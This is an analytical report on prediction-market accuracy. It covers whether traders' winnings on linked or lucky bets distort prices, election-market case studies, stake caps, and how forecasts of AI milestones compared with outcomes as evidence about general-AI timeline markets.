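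Kendall and Oprea (2018), in *Are biased beliefs fit to survive?*, found evidence more favorable to market selection. Their participants divided their wealth between spending and two securities whose values depended on a difficult reasoning problem. Most got the problem badly wrong and spent too much, while the minority who reasoned correctly spent close to the optimal amount. This association should speed up the transfer of money to accurate traders, which eases the earlier worry about good forecasters who cash out too often. But a careful person can work out the answer to a reasoning problem, so the result may not carry over to timelines, where patience and accuracy may be only weakly related.

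People in real markets also decide how much to bet on each question. When Enke, Graeber and Oprea let participants in betting markets choose their stakes, this reduced some errors in the overall price but not others, depending on whether the people who made a mistake were also less confident. On AI timelines, a run of wins on milestones could raise a trader's confidence without improving her judgement of the date. Her stakes would then grow faster than her wealth, and the price would be closer to her estimate than the money-weighted average of traders' estimates is.

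None of these experiments directly tests the effect of wealth reallocation. A direct test would let people win money on one kind of question and bet it on another, then measure how far the price on the second question moved.

### When the payout is years away

Correcting a price takes money, and on a timeline contract that money may be tied up for years. Suppose a contract on general AI will pay out in eight years, the exchange pays no interest on open positions, and savings elsewhere earn 4% a year. A trader who gives the event a 45% chance expects a "no" contract to pay 55 cents on average, which is worth about 40 cents today. She should therefore buy "no" only if the "yes" price is above 60 cents, and by the same reasoning buy "yes" only below 33 cents. If she plans to hold until the payout, she has no reason to trade at prices in between. For a contract that pays out in three months,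 that range would be only about one cent wide.

The delay restrains optimists too. Someone who gives the event a 70% chance should pay no more than 51 cents. The delay mainly keeps prices where they are, so a push that other traders would quickly undo on a milestone contract can last for years on a timeline contract. Paying interest on open positions would narrow the range, and *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (2026) studies this.

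Traders can also sell before the payout, which weakens this argument. A trader who expects the price to fall from 55 to 45 cents within a few months has a good reason to bet against it now. But she has to believe that others will soon agree with her, so she is betting on what other traders will do as much as on AI.

Linked contracts make recovery even harder. Rasooly and Rozzi avoided betting on closely related markets, so a separate group of traders with money to spare could respond to each of their pushes. Optimists who have just had a good year would probably buy many AI contracts at once. Suppose an outsider pushes ten perfectly linked markets up by 5 points each, and the same eleven traders with 1,100 units between them have to correct all ten. Since the ten contracts amount to one large bet, the traders can't bet as much on each as they would on a single market. About 4.5 of the 5 points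 would remain in every market, instead of 2.4.

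## Trading records: whether winners are skilled and whether they set prices

No experiment has followed winners from one kind of question to another, but exchanges record real winners' trades. Polymarket settles every trade on a public blockchain, so researchers can add up each account's profits and see whether it kept winning. A small minority of traders seem skilled, and they do much to keep prices accurate. But most profits go to accounts whose records look no better than luck.

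### Testing for skill by reversing the bets

The largest study is *Prediction Market Accuracy* (April 2026), a working paper by Roberto Gómez-Cram of London Business School and three colleagues. It covers 1.72 million Polymarket accounts, which traded $13.76 billion across 210,322 markets between 2023 and 2025. *Per-Market Information Leakage and Order-Flow Skill* (Nechepurenko, 2026) describes the study's method, sign randomisation.

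The researchers keep the markets, sizes, prices and times of an account's trades. For each event, they toss a virtual coin, and on tails they reverse every trade the account made in that event. Someone who bought 100 contracts at 40 cents and made $60 would lose $60 after a reversal. The researchers repeat this 10,000 times and call the account a skilled winner if its real profit is higher than at least 95% of the simulated profits.

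Suppose a trader makes ten even-money bets of $100 on separate events and wins nine, for a profit of $800. Someone betting by coin toss would do that well only about 1% of the time, so she counts as skilled. A trader who made the same $800 on one large bet, with mixed results elsewhere, counts as lucky, because someone betting by coin toss would win a single bet half the time.

| Class | Share of accounts | Meaning |
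|---|---|---|
| Skilled winners | 3.14% | Made more than at least 95% of the simulations |
| Lucky winners | 29.0% | Made money, but not enough to rule out chance |
| Unlucky losers | 61.4% | Lost money, but no more than chance could explain |
| Unskilled losers | 6.4% | Did worse than at least 95% of the simulations |
| Market makers | 0.1% | Earn money by offering to trade on both sides |

About one guesser in twenty would pass this test by chance, so the 3.14% is weak evidence of skill on its own. Persistent skill across events is better evidence. The researchers sorted accounts using some of the events and then tested them again on others. Of the accounts classified as skilled in one sample, 44% were also classified as skilled in the other, compared with about 10% of active mutual funds in a similar test.

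Profit was a poor guide to skill. According to Digital Today, the top earners and the skilled group overlapped by only 12%. Skilled winners and market makers together took just over 30% of all gains, and lucky winners took about 69%. The Jerusalem Post reports that around 60% of the lucky winners lost money on a separate set of events. That is close to the loss rate for all accounts, about two thirds, so a lucky winner's past profit seems to have predicted very little about later results.

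Some of these lucky winners must be skilled traders who haven't bet often enough to prove it. Someone who wins 60% of even-money bets would pass the test only about 13% of the time after 20 independent bets. But market payouts don't distinguish these traders from the others either, so all of them end up with more money.

The skilled group's trades predicted both the next price change and the final outcome, and prices were more accurate when the group did more of the trading. In *How are prediction markets like Polymarket more accurate than Wall Street analysts?*, Gómez-Cram adds that the majority of accounts generate most of the volume without improving accuracy. So Polymarket prices are accurate partly because skilled traders react quickly to news. They can do that without owning most of the money, as long as they have enough free to trade when a price is wrong.

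The test doesn't measure a trader's skill at choosing markets or sizing bets, since it keeps both fixed. It also pools very different topics, and Nechepurenko points out that a skilled basketball bettor looks the same as someone who trades on classified information.

The researchers looked for insiders separately, because an insider may bet on only one event and the skill test needs at least ten. They flagged 1,950 accounts that opened shortly before a single event and stopped trading after it. Digital Today reports that a dollar from these accounts moved the price 7 to 12 times as much as a dollar from a skilled trader. An account with good information and little money can therefore move the price a lot, though only for that event.

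### How linked bets pass as skill

The sign-randomisation test accounts for links between bets on the same event, but not between bets on different events. It tosses an independent coin for each event to decide whether to reverse all the trades in it, so buying "Trump wins" and selling "Harris wins" counts as a single success.

That matters because Polymarket often lists closely related questions as separate events. A diagram of the exchange's contract structure in *Polymarket-v1 Database* (Qin and Yang, 2026) shows the 2024 presidential election winner and the popular vote as two events within one series. Donald Trump won both, as well as all seven battleground states, and Republicans won the Senate. If each of those ten results was its own event, someone who put the same even-money bet on every one would have won all ten. The chance of winning ten independent even-money bets by luck is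 1 in 1,024, so the test would classify the trader as skilled based on what was largely one political judgement.

The same problem applies to AI milestones. In the earlier example, half of all years are fast, and each of ten milestones has a 90% chance of arriving in a fast year and a 10% chance otherwise. A trader who buys all ten contracts every year, whatever the evidence, wins at least nine of them in 37% of years, and passes the test each time. If the test reversed all ten bets together, half of the simulations would match her profit, so she would never pass.

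Testing her again on held-out events may not catch her. Nechepurenko describes the second sample as a random selection of events, so a single fast year can supply events to both samples. Suppose she buys 20 such contracts in one year and the researchers split them at random into two groups of ten. If she passes the test on one group, she passes it on the other about 74% of the time. If the two groups came from different years, the figure would be 37%, the same as for anyone who buys everything. Some of the 44% persistence on Polymarket could come from similar links between events, although many of the events there, such as individual sports matches, have little in common.

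Jia and Sun (2027), in *Beyond Profit Rankings*, tested for skill in simulations of 1,101 promising Polymarket wallets. When their test ignored links between events, 12.5% to 39.4% of the wallets it labelled skilled had no skill, compared with 0.4% to 0.6% when it modelled the links correctly. Modelling the links in real markets requires knowing which events are linked, and nobody has a complete list for AI.

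### One election and its winners

Harry Crane and Koleman Strumpf studied a single set of linked bets in *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets*. Kalshi gave them anonymous trading records for its 2024 election markets, from 4 October, when the markets opened, to election day, 5 November. They grouped users by number of trades.

| Number of trades | Share of users | Share of volume | Return on money traded | Share of main-contract money on Trump |
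|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.0% | 0.1% | −55.9% | 27.4% |
| 2 to 10 | 57.4% | 1.9% | −9.6% | 56.2% |
| 11 to 100 | 24.3% | 4.7% | −9.5% | 58.7% |
| 101 to 5,000 | 5.1% | 14.6% | −1.6% | 68.2% |
| More than 5,000 | 0.2% | 78.7% | +1.5% | 63.5% |

The busiest traders did nearly four fifths of the trading, had the best returns and favoured the candidate who won. This looks like successful market selection, but Crane and Strumpf warn that the groups are partly sorted by outcome. Traders may stop after losing their first bet, while those whose bets gain value have more capital to continue.

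If traders tend to quit after losing, that alone can make returns rise with activity, even when nobody has any skill. Suppose everyone makes $1 bets at even odds and quits after the first loss. Half of them make one bet and lose 100% of their stake. One in 32 makes exactly five bets, wins four and earns 60%. The average profit across everyone is zero, but a researcher who looked only at the frequent traders would see a group of winners.

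Crane and Strumpf find that the side people took explains about half of the differences in their returns. All of these bets depended on one election night. They compared how often each group's purchases won with how often the prices paid implied they should win. Every purchase on the two main contracts wins under one result and loses under the other, so it's easy to work out how the same trades would have done if Harris had won.

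| Group | Win rate implied by prices paid | Actual win rate | Win rate if Harris had won |
|---|---|---|---|
| One trade only | 43.8% | 27.5% | 72.5% |
| Over 100 trades, mostly on one side | 51.0% | 59.6% | 40.4% |
| Over 100 trades, on both sides | 51.4% | 50.7% | 49.3% |

The active traders who took one side look skilled because Trump won. If Harris had won, they would have looked foolish, and the people who made one trade would have looked like the best forecasters on the exchange. A standard score that treats each purchase as independent puts the one-sided group nearly 26 standard deviations above chance. According to the paper, the score shouldn't be read that way because every purchase resolves on the same election, and the group's success can't be told apart from luck.

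The two-sided traders would have paid about fair prices under either result. They supplied about four fifths of the volume from people with more than 100 trades, and 92% of the volume from people with more than 5,000. They make their money mostly from small differences between buying and selling prices. Money that flows to traders like these doesn't push the price towards any particular view, and it gives them more to trade with when someone else pushes it.

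Crane and Strumpf also found that how heavy traders bet was unrelated to the politics of their home areas. A 10-point rise in a neighbourhood's Republican vote was associated with about 5 points more money on Republican positions among casual traders, but less than 1 point more among those with more than 100 trades. So the heavy traders, whose money set Kalshi's price, weren't simply betting on their political preferences. This result alone can't show whether they judged the election well.

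### The French trader and the Romney backer

While Kalshi's traders were placing these bets, one trader was building a much larger position on Polymarket, reportedly betting more than $30 million on Trump through several accounts. Polymarket's price for Trump averaged 59.5 cents in the final month, 2.4 cents above Kalshi's and one to two cents above those of the Betfair exchange and British bookmakers. Crane and Strumpf don't estimate how much of that gap he caused. The gap could also understate his effect, because people who trade on several exchanges may have spread part of the price increase to the others.

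The economist Rajiv Sethi suggested at the time that manipulation probably explained the price, but withdrew this two weeks later, when the trader's identity and motive were known. The trader was a Frenchman who thought the polls were wrong. According to press reports, he had paid for surveys that asked people how they expected their neighbours to vote, and he bet on several linked outcomes, including the popular vote and individual states. He won most of these bets.

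His success is much weaker evidence of skill than his profit suggests. If he gave Trump a 70% chance while the market gave 60%, Trump's victory favours his view over the market's by only 7 to 6, or about 1.17 to 1. A Kelly bettor with his beliefs would have grown his money by the same factor on the main contract, while someone who staked everything at 60 cents would have multiplied it by 1.67. Linked contracts add little evidence because they mostly paid out for the same reason. The surveys are a better reason to trust him because they gave him information that others lacked, though a method that worked in one election could fail in the next.

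In 2012, another wealthy trader made the opposite bet and lost. Using trading records from the now-defunct exchange Intrade, David Rothschild and Sethi found that a single trader accounted for about a third of the money bet on Mitt Romney in the last two weeks of the campaign. In Crane and Strumpf's summary of the finding, prices leaned towards the best-funded traders instead of the best-informed.

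In both elections, the trader's money came mostly from outside the market, so neither trader's influence was a wealth effect in this report's sense. But the two cases show how much one committed person can influence a price. The winner's influence could grow at the next election while the loser's shrinks, even though each was right or wrong only once.

### Caps on what one person can bet

PredictIt, a small American exchange, limited each trader to $850 per contract, so past winnings above that amount gave a trader no extra weight in any one market. If wealth mostly improves prices, PredictIt should be less accurate than exchanges without a cap.

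PredictIt, which capped how much each trader could bet, forecast the 2024 presidential race less accurately than four markets without such a cap. Crane and Strumpf compared them over the last month of the campaign using the Brier score, which is the squared difference between a probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), so lower scores are better. PredictIt scored 0.219, and the other four scored between 0.166 and 0.185. Crane and Strumpf conclude that the cap kept profit-motivated traders from accounting for enough of the volume to set the price.

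This comparison also rests on one result. Each score is almost exactly what the average probability for Trump would produce, so the ranking follows who gave him the highest chance.

| Forecaster | Average probability for Trump | Brier score | Approximate score if Harris had won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polymarket | 59.5% | 0.166 | 0.354 |
| Kalshi | 57.1% | 0.185 | 0.326 |
| PredictIt | 53% | 0.219 | 0.281 |
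| Three poll-based models | 50% to 51% | 0.241 to 0.252 | 0.25 to 0.26 |

If Harris had won, the ranking would have reversed, and people might now cite 2024 as proof that caps protect prices from rich traders. PredictIt and Kalshi scored similarly on the four other contests they both covered. PredictIt scored 0.193 against Kalshi's 0.182 on the presidential races in Georgia and Wisconsin, and 0.119 against 0.117 on two Senate races. Those results were also tied to the national swing.

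A cap on stakes would reduce a wealth effect but not remove it. In the earlier market, Fast gives general AI a 70% chance by some year, Slow gives it 20%, and a football winner with $8,000 joins on Fast's side, raising the price from 45 to 65 cents. If nobody could stake more than $850, the price would be about 61 cents. The cap helps more when the winner is richer. With $80,000, he would push the price above 69 cents without a cap, but it would still be about 61 cents with one. If the cap applied to each contract separately, he could also stake $850 on each of several linked contracts, so one lucky call could still make him a fortune.

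### Who holds the money, and whether they keep winning

Trading on Polymarket is highly concentrated. Hosseinzadeh, Hosseiny and Jafari (2026), in *Political Orientation and Participation in Prediction Markets*, found that 1% of wallets account for 79.2% of all trading. Qin and Yang found that the top 1% did 84.1% of the volume among people who post offers and 69.7% among those who accept them.

These figures don't measure wealth shares directly, because volume counts the same dollars again each time someone trades them. Wealth could also be more concentrated than it appears from wallet data, since one person can use several wallets, as the French trader did.

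Profits are just as concentrated. Akey, Grégoire and colleagues (2026) analyzed 588 million trades in *Who Wins and Who Loses in Prediction Markets* and found that the top 1% of profitable users took 76.5% of all profits. In 2026, Jia and Sun found that 68.7% of 1.54 million wallets lost money, while the top 1% of all wallets took 89.2% of the profits.

Akey and colleagues found that successful traders tend to post offers and wait for someone to accept them, while unsuccessful ones accept whatever price is available. Much of the winners' profit therefore comes from patience about prices rather than bold forecasts. This eases the concern about wealth effects, because patient traders often have no strong opinion on the outcome. But patience doesn't help much with judging when general AI will arrive, so any opinion they do have on that question deserves no extra weight.

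The evidence on whether winners keep winning is mixed. Akey and colleagues found that good months tended modestly to follow good months, but they say this may reflect which accounts stay in the sample. Jia and Sun studied only wallets that had already won often, with at least 20 resolved events and a win rate of 65% or more over the previous 180 days. A wallet that made money in one week had 2.63 times the odds of making money in the next.

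Much of that advantage came from weeks with no profit or loss, which often mean that a wallet was inactive. Once Jia and Sun removed those weeks, knowing the previous week's result barely helped, improving the Brier score only from 0.2480 to 0.2459. Always answering 50% scores 0.25.

Hosseinzadeh and colleagues provide some evidence on where winners' money goes next. They looked at the other trades made in October 2024 by people who had bought only Trump or only Harris contracts in September. Among those who had spent at least $2,788, the two camps spread their money across other subjects in fairly similar ways. Small buyers in the two camps differed more, though in dollar terms the contrast could be due to chance. If money moved from one camp to the other, it might therefore go to the same subjects but be held by people with different opinions.

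They also found a divide between sports and other subjects. After adjusting for how much people traded overall, pairs of sports usually shared more money than expected, as did pairs of other subjects, but only 2 of 104 pairs that combined a sport with another subject did. The researchers tested this split after noticing it in the data, so it needs confirmation. If it holds, winnings from football are less likely to reach AI markets than the size of sports betting would suggest, and winnings from politics or cryptocurrency are more likely to.

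*Crowd Prediction Systems* (2024) compares markets with polls in which people state probabilities, and finds the two equally effective at identifying elite forecasters. Polls therefore make it possible to give good forecasters more weight without transferring other people's money to them. Someone combining poll forecasts can also count ten correlated successes as one, which a market can't do once it has paid out.

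### Skill at picking dates

A timeline question is mostly about when something will happen, and predicting that may take different skills from predicting whether it will happen. *Whether Is Not When* (Fan, Sun and Zhao, 2026) separated these skills on Polymarket, using questions about geopolitical conflict that the exchange lists with several deadlines, such as whether the United States would strike Iran by the end of February, March or December. Contracts on general AI by 2028, 2030 and 2035 would be a similar set.

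Let p be the price of a contract with an early deadline, π the price of the contract with the latest deadline, and G their ratio p/π. G is the market's probability that the event will meet the early deadline if it happens at all. Let y be 1 if the early contract pays out and 0 if it doesn't, and let Y be the same for the latest one. The profit on one contract is

y − p = G(Y − π) + Y(y − G).

The first term on the right is profit from betting on whether the event happens, and the second is profit from betting on when. One week before the strike on Iran on 28 February 2026, the contract for that date cost 20 cents and the December contract cost 75 cents, so G was about 27%. Someone who bought the February contract made 80 cents, about 7 from being right that a strike would happen and 73 from being right about the date. If the strike had come in March, the buyer would still have gained the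 7 cents but lost 27 on timing, a net loss of 20 cents.

Across 338 sets of contracts and 491,000 accounts, a small group of large accounts earned most of the profit from timing, but only about one eighth of the information in prices concerned timing. Fan and colleagues also found that, once the current price was known, no group's trades helped to predict that an event would happen within days. The successful accounts may still have helped to make those prices accurate in the first place.

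To test for skill, the researchers also reversed all of an account's trades on one set of deadlines together, which is a stricter test for linked bets than reversing each contract separately. But they still treated two sets about the same conflict as separate. Geopolitical events may also be unusually hard to time, because governments hide their plans. AI laboratories hide some of their plans too, but outcomes on the longer AI deadlines depend on research that nobody has done yet.

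### Copying the winners

Winners can also influence prices with other people's money. Polymarket's trades are public, so several services rank profitable wallets and let users follow them, and some traders copy each purchase automatically. If copiers with $1,000 join Fast's side of the timeline contract when she and Slow have $1,000 each, the price rises from 45 to 53 cents. The price would rise as much if Fast doubled her own money, but copying requires only that people trust her record.

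Copying other traders can make a distortion worse, because a ranking by profit gives the most weight to the big winners, and few of them were in the skilled group. A trader who had one lucky year on AI milestones would attract followers just when her record was most misleading.

Jia and Sun tested how well copying works with a program that copied selected wallets between 13 and 24 October 2026. Its 283 simulated purchases made a profit of $44, but would have lost $12 without one bet on a cryptocurrency. With real money, 20 purchases of about $1 each lost $3 in total. The program paid more than the wallet it was copying in 13 of those 20 purchases, and an average of 0.6 cents more per contract across all 20.

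A test this short and small can't show whether copying is profitable in general. It does show that copiers arrive late and pay more, which limits the damage. If they lose money, they should eventually stop. On a timeline contract, though, they may not find out for years that they are losing money, and in the meantime the rising price makes both the winner and her followers look right.

### When prices follow accuracy and when they follow money

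The strongest evidence for accuracy comes from large markets with active traders on both sides. Kalshi's presidential and Senate prices were more accurate than the poll-based models, and its state and Senate contracts drew $48 million and $10 million respectively. Kalshi did worse in 24 House races, with a Brier score of 0.241 against 0.192 for the polling site FiveThirtyEight. Those contracts opened six days before the election and drew $236,000 in total, or about $10,000 each. Crane and Strumpf say the sample is too small to tell whether thin trading or just a bad week explains the result. Still, many AI markets are closer in size to these House contracts than to the presidential ones.

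Larger bets don't guarantee better prices, even in big markets. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* compares Kalshi trades of different sizes in political markets. By the paper's estimates of how far prices lean towards 50%, events priced at 70 cents happened about 73% of the time in trades of one contract and about 81% of the time in trades of more than 100 contracts, so the large trades were priced less accurately. In sport, trade size made almost no difference, and the political result wasn't robust on Polymarket.

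Experience does not remove every error. People have long overpaid for unlikely outcomes in horse racing, and *The Favorite-Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (2026) finds that buyers of cheap contracts on Polymarket lose money at every level of experience. If market selection worked quickly, the remaining traders should no longer make this mistake. The average loss is small, however, at 0.2 to 0.3 cents per contract priced below 30 cents in Qin and Yang's data.

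Polymarket's prices can be fairly accurate even though most gains go to accounts whose records don't demonstrate skill, probably because those accounts mostly win on unrelated events. One trader gets lucky on a tennis match, another on the price of bitcoin and a third on an election in Romania. When they bet on a new question, their opinions vary as much as everyone else's, so their extra money has little effect on the price. The skilled minority can then correct the remaining error.

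This protection fails when bets are correlated. Suppose half of the money in a timeline market belongs to people who give general AI a 70% chance by some date, and half to people who give it 20%, so the price is 45 cents. If a fifth of all the money changes hands through luck on unrelated questions, each side wins about as much as it loses, and the price hardly moves. If the same amount changes hands after a fast year for AI milestones, nearly all of it goes from the pessimists to the optimists, who then hold 70% of the money, and the price rises to 55 cents.

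## AI questions: who has won, and what that says about timelines

A year of fast AI progress moves money from pessimists to optimists only if it surprises the market. That transfer distorts timeline prices only if the winners and losers also disagree about timelines and the wins are weak evidence for the winners' views. Since 2022, most surprises on AI questions have been in the same direction, but the people who predicted those questions best have not shared a particular view of the long run.

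### Milestones arrived sooner than most forecasters expected

The oldest forecasts in the table below come from a 2022 tournament with 169 participants. Some were experts in the subject and others were superforecasters, people with proven records in earlier forecasting contests. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that have resolved.

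Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scores an AI Digest survey in which 421 people predicted, around the start of 2025, where AI would stand at the end of the year. Two more forecasts come from the Forecasting Research Institute's regular survey of AI experts, described in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) and the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The last forecast is the median of 755 Metaculus users in the second half of 2026. The actual result is the ARC Prize figure that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026).

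| Question | Forecast | Result | Forecast was |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI reaches gold level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by mid-2025 | 2.3% (superforecasters) and 8.6% (experts), in 2022 | Yes, July 2025 | Too slow |
| Best score on Cybench (cybersecurity), end of 2025 | 62% | 82% | Too slow |
| Best score on OSWorld (computer use), end of 2025 | 60% | 72.6% | Too slow |
| Best score on FrontierMath (very hard mathematics), end of 2025 | 40% | 40.7% | About right |
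| Best score on RE-Bench (AI research tasks, human experts = 1), end of 2025 | 1.1 | 1.13 | About right |
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified (fixing software), end of 2025 | 88% | 80.9% | Too fast |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, end of 2025 | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | Too slow |
| Longest software task that AI completes 80% of the time, end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by 8 May 2026 | Too slow |
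| AI solves, or helps to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040 | 60% | Riemann hypothesis, November 2026 | Too slow |
| Best score on ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles), end of 2026 | 96.5% | 95.8% by November 2026 | About right |

The two panel questions show how quickly events could overtake a forecast. The panel answered the question on software tasks between 20 April and 11 May 2026, when the record stood at 1.5 hours. On 8 May the evaluator METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos model, so AI had nearly reached the year-end forecast before the survey closed. For the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous questions in mathematics, a 60% chance by 2040 works out to about 6% a year if the yearly chance is constant, and the proof came within about a year and a half.

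Six of the seven clear misses predicted slower progress than occurred. A shared cause would produce this pattern more often than chance would. But if each miss were independent and equally likely to be too slow or too fast, at least six of the seven would still err in the same direction one time in eight.

Other evidence makes chance a less likely explanation. The 2022 tournament also asked about scores on three language and mathematics benchmarks, and AI beat expectations on all three. Across these and the olympiad question, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts gave them 24.6%. The same people weren't simply cautious about technology in general, since they were too optimistic about green technology. For example, the superforecasters' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable power was $4.50 per kilogram, and the actual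 cost was $7.50.

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts over the previous 18 months and found the same ordering. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and experts were closer but still underestimated it. Those who were too optimistic were mostly leaders of AI companies, and only slightly so. Todd found that his own optimistic forecast, published in March 2025, had also been too slow.

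The misses went in both directions, however. Respondents to the AI Digest survey were unusually optimistic about AI, and they still underestimated revenue by almost half. But they came close on two of the five benchmarks and overestimated a third. They also expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, but about 0.6% did. Someone who bet on fast progress on every question would have lost some of those bets.

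Epoch AI also found that scores on the five benchmarks tend to rise together, perhaps because one underlying level of capability drives them all.

### Barnett and Besiroglu's bet on seven milestones

In April 2022, a forum post put the chance above 30% that AI would reach extremely dangerous levels within three to seven years. Barnett and Besiroglu, in *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, offered to bet up to $1,000 against this view. They bet that no more than one of these events would happen by a deadline:

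- a model scores over 80% on every task in MMLU, a broad set of exam questions
- a laboratory spends more than 10³⁰ operations, or $1 billion of computing at market prices, on one training run
- a model scores over 90% on the MATH benchmark without a calculator
- a model solves over 80% of the competition-level problems in APPS at the first attempt
- an AI wins gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad
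- a robot reliably empties a dishwasher at close to human speed
- Tesla's self-driving system makes fewer than one major mistake per 100,000 miles.

They offered even odds for a deadline of 1 January 2026. For 1 January 2030, a taker would risk $3 to win $1. Two people accepted. One took the 2030 bet, staking $1,500 against $500. The other, who had written the original post and by then retracted it, took the 2026 bet.

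Better language models would bring most of these milestones at about the same time, and the giant training run would help produce such models. The two physical tasks, driving and handling objects, are different. According to the original post, they need excellent models of the physical world, which an AI might lack even if it were extremely good at writing software.

The sceptics lost long before the deadline. Matthew Barnett wrote in November 2022 that he would probably lose, and he conceded in March 2023. Tamay Besiroglu conceded in December 2023, 19 months before AI systems reached gold level at the olympiad.

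Barnett explained in a comment on Manifold's *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines* that his timelines had been too long and that he hadn't thought carefully about the milestones. Extrapolating existing trends would have shown him that he would probably lose. On MMLU, for instance, random guessing scores 25%, so the 80% milestone was easier to reach than it looked.

Only the first of those reasons bears on general AI. Anyone can misjudge a benchmark by neglecting its trend line, and that mistake is little evidence of when AI will transform the economy. When Barnett offered the bet, he argued similarly that there was a huge gap between doing well on a few benchmarks and reshaping the economy. He could have lost the bet and kept his view of timelines, but he changed it before any money moved, so the change came from information rather than a transfer of wealth.

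The basket also limited how much money could move. Suppose the takers gave a 60% chance to two or more milestones, the sceptics gave 30%, and both used Kelly stakes. A win would double the takers' money relative to the sceptics'. If they had instead traded four of the linked milestones as separate contracts, with the same 60% and 30% on each, and all four had happened, the takers' relative wealth would have grown 16-fold. If the milestones were perfectly linked, only the doubling would be correct, and the remaining factor of eight would come from counting the same evidence again. An exchange that listed baskets of AI milestones would therefore reduce the distortion, although traders would learn less about each milestone.

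### How much money a run of AI questions could move

Suppose two traders each started with $1,000 and made Kelly bets on the tournament's four AI questions, treating them as independent. One used the superforecasters' probabilities and the other used the experts'. Each payout would multiply the ratio of their wealth by the ratio of the probabilities they gave to the result.

| Question | Superforecasters | Experts | Gain in experts' relative wealth |
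|---|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 times |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 times |
| QuALITY score (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 times |
| Mathematics olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 times |
| All four | | | 65 times |

The expert would end with 98.5% of the money. If the four questions had a correlation of 0.5, they would be equivalent to about 1.6 independent questions by the effective-number formula. The evidence would then favour the expert by roughly 5 to 1, which would justify a share of about 84%.

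The tournament also asked whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by 2030 that general AI exists. Superforecasters put the chance at 1% and experts at 9%. If the two groups had equal money, the contract would cost 5 cents. It would cost 8.9 cents after the four AI payouts, or 7.7 cents using the wealth shares that allow for correlation.

Even the lower of those two prices assumes that skill on benchmark questions carries over fully to the question about 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that experts and superforecasters were almost equally accurate over all 38 resolved questions, which also covered subjects such as nuclear weapons and renewable energy. The AI questions alone give a strong reason to prefer the experts' 9%, if a benchmark score is good evidence about general AI, but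 the full set gives little reason to.

### Near-term accuracy and long-run views

The institute tested whether more accurate forecasters had different long-run views. It ranked participants by accuracy on the 38 questions, split them into quarters and compared the quarters' estimates of several catastrophic risks by 2100. Every correlation between accuracy and these estimates was close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

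This test has weaknesses as a guide to AI timelines. It covered risks, and someone can expect general AI soon without expecting a catastrophe. Thirty-eight questions on mixed subjects also measure skill imprecisely, which pulls any correlation towards zero. The result is therefore consistent with a modest link between good forecasting and particular long-run views, but harder to reconcile with a strong link.

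The AI Digest survey is more relevant because it covered only AI and included a question about when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. Respondents who expected this by 2030 scored slightly worse on the 2025 questions than those who expected it later, but the difference could easily be chance.

Before the results were in, the early group had forecast faster progress on benchmarks than the other group. Epoch AI explains why the gap was smaller than one might expect. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize, expects general AI to take decades, mainly because he thinks benchmarks are a poor measure of progress towards it. Someone with that view can predict rapid gains on benchmarks, win those bets, and still buy "no" on general AI by 2035.

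However, half of the respondents expected such machines by 2030, and 90% by 2040. The survey compared people whose forecasts differed by several years, so it provides little evidence about traders who expect general AI in the 2070s. Those traders may well have done worse in 2025.

These two data sets are too small to show that accuracy on milestones is unrelated to accuracy on timelines. But they are evidence against giving a benchmark winner's opinion on timelines eight ninths of the weight, as the market did with Fast's in the earlier example.

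The expert panel shows how far opinions can shift without bets. In 2022 superforecasters expected slower AI progress than experts did. By spring 2026 the panel's superforecasters expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks by 2028, while the experts expected this by 2030. The superforecasters also expected general AI in 2047, compared with 2050 for the experts. Between the summer of 2025 and spring 2026, they had raised their estimates of AI's impact by 2040 about twice as much as the experts had. If superforecasters had already lost most of their money in a market by betting on slow progress, their new forecasts would have had little effect on its prices.

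### Weighting forecasters by record

*Crowd Prediction Systems*, by Pavel Atanasov and colleagues, compares markets and polls using a forecasting tournament that the American intelligence agencies' research arm ran from 2011 to 2015. Each season, organisers selected the top 2% of participants. In the fourth season, the researchers compared these small groups with crowds about three times as large, in both markets and polls.

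The small elite groups were more accurate in both markets and polls, and their advantage was much larger than the difference between the two systems, which were statistically tied. So giving weight to people with good records clearly can work. But the records in this tournament covered hundreds of questions over several seasons and many parts of the world.

Market earnings were a noisier measure of skill than poll scores, because a poll's scoring rule limits how much one bad forecast can lower a score, while one large bet can determine a trader's earnings for the season. Markets identified the elite as well as polls did, but among other participants, earnings predicted the next season's performance less reliably than poll scores did. Many traders on AI questions have records much shorter than a season of that tournament, so they are more like the participants below the elite.

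The type of market mattered too. In an experiment with over 1,300 forecasters and 147 questions, markets with an automated market maker beat order-book markets, in which traders have to find each other's offers, especially on questions with little activity. Earlier work by Atanasov and colleagues found that order-book markets were less accurate than team polls when the result was months away, and caught up only in the last few weeks. Kalshi and Polymarket use order books, and a timeline contract is more than a few weeks from its payout for nearly all the time it trades.

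A forecasting record in one subject may not transfer to another. Superforecasters earn that title mainly on geopolitical questions, and on AI in 2022 they did worse than people who knew the field. Anyone weighting AI forecasters by record should use their record on AI, count linked results from the same year as roughly one result, and start from equal weights. Equal weighting is a strong starting point because, in the 2022 tournament, the median of everyone's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than the individual forecasters.

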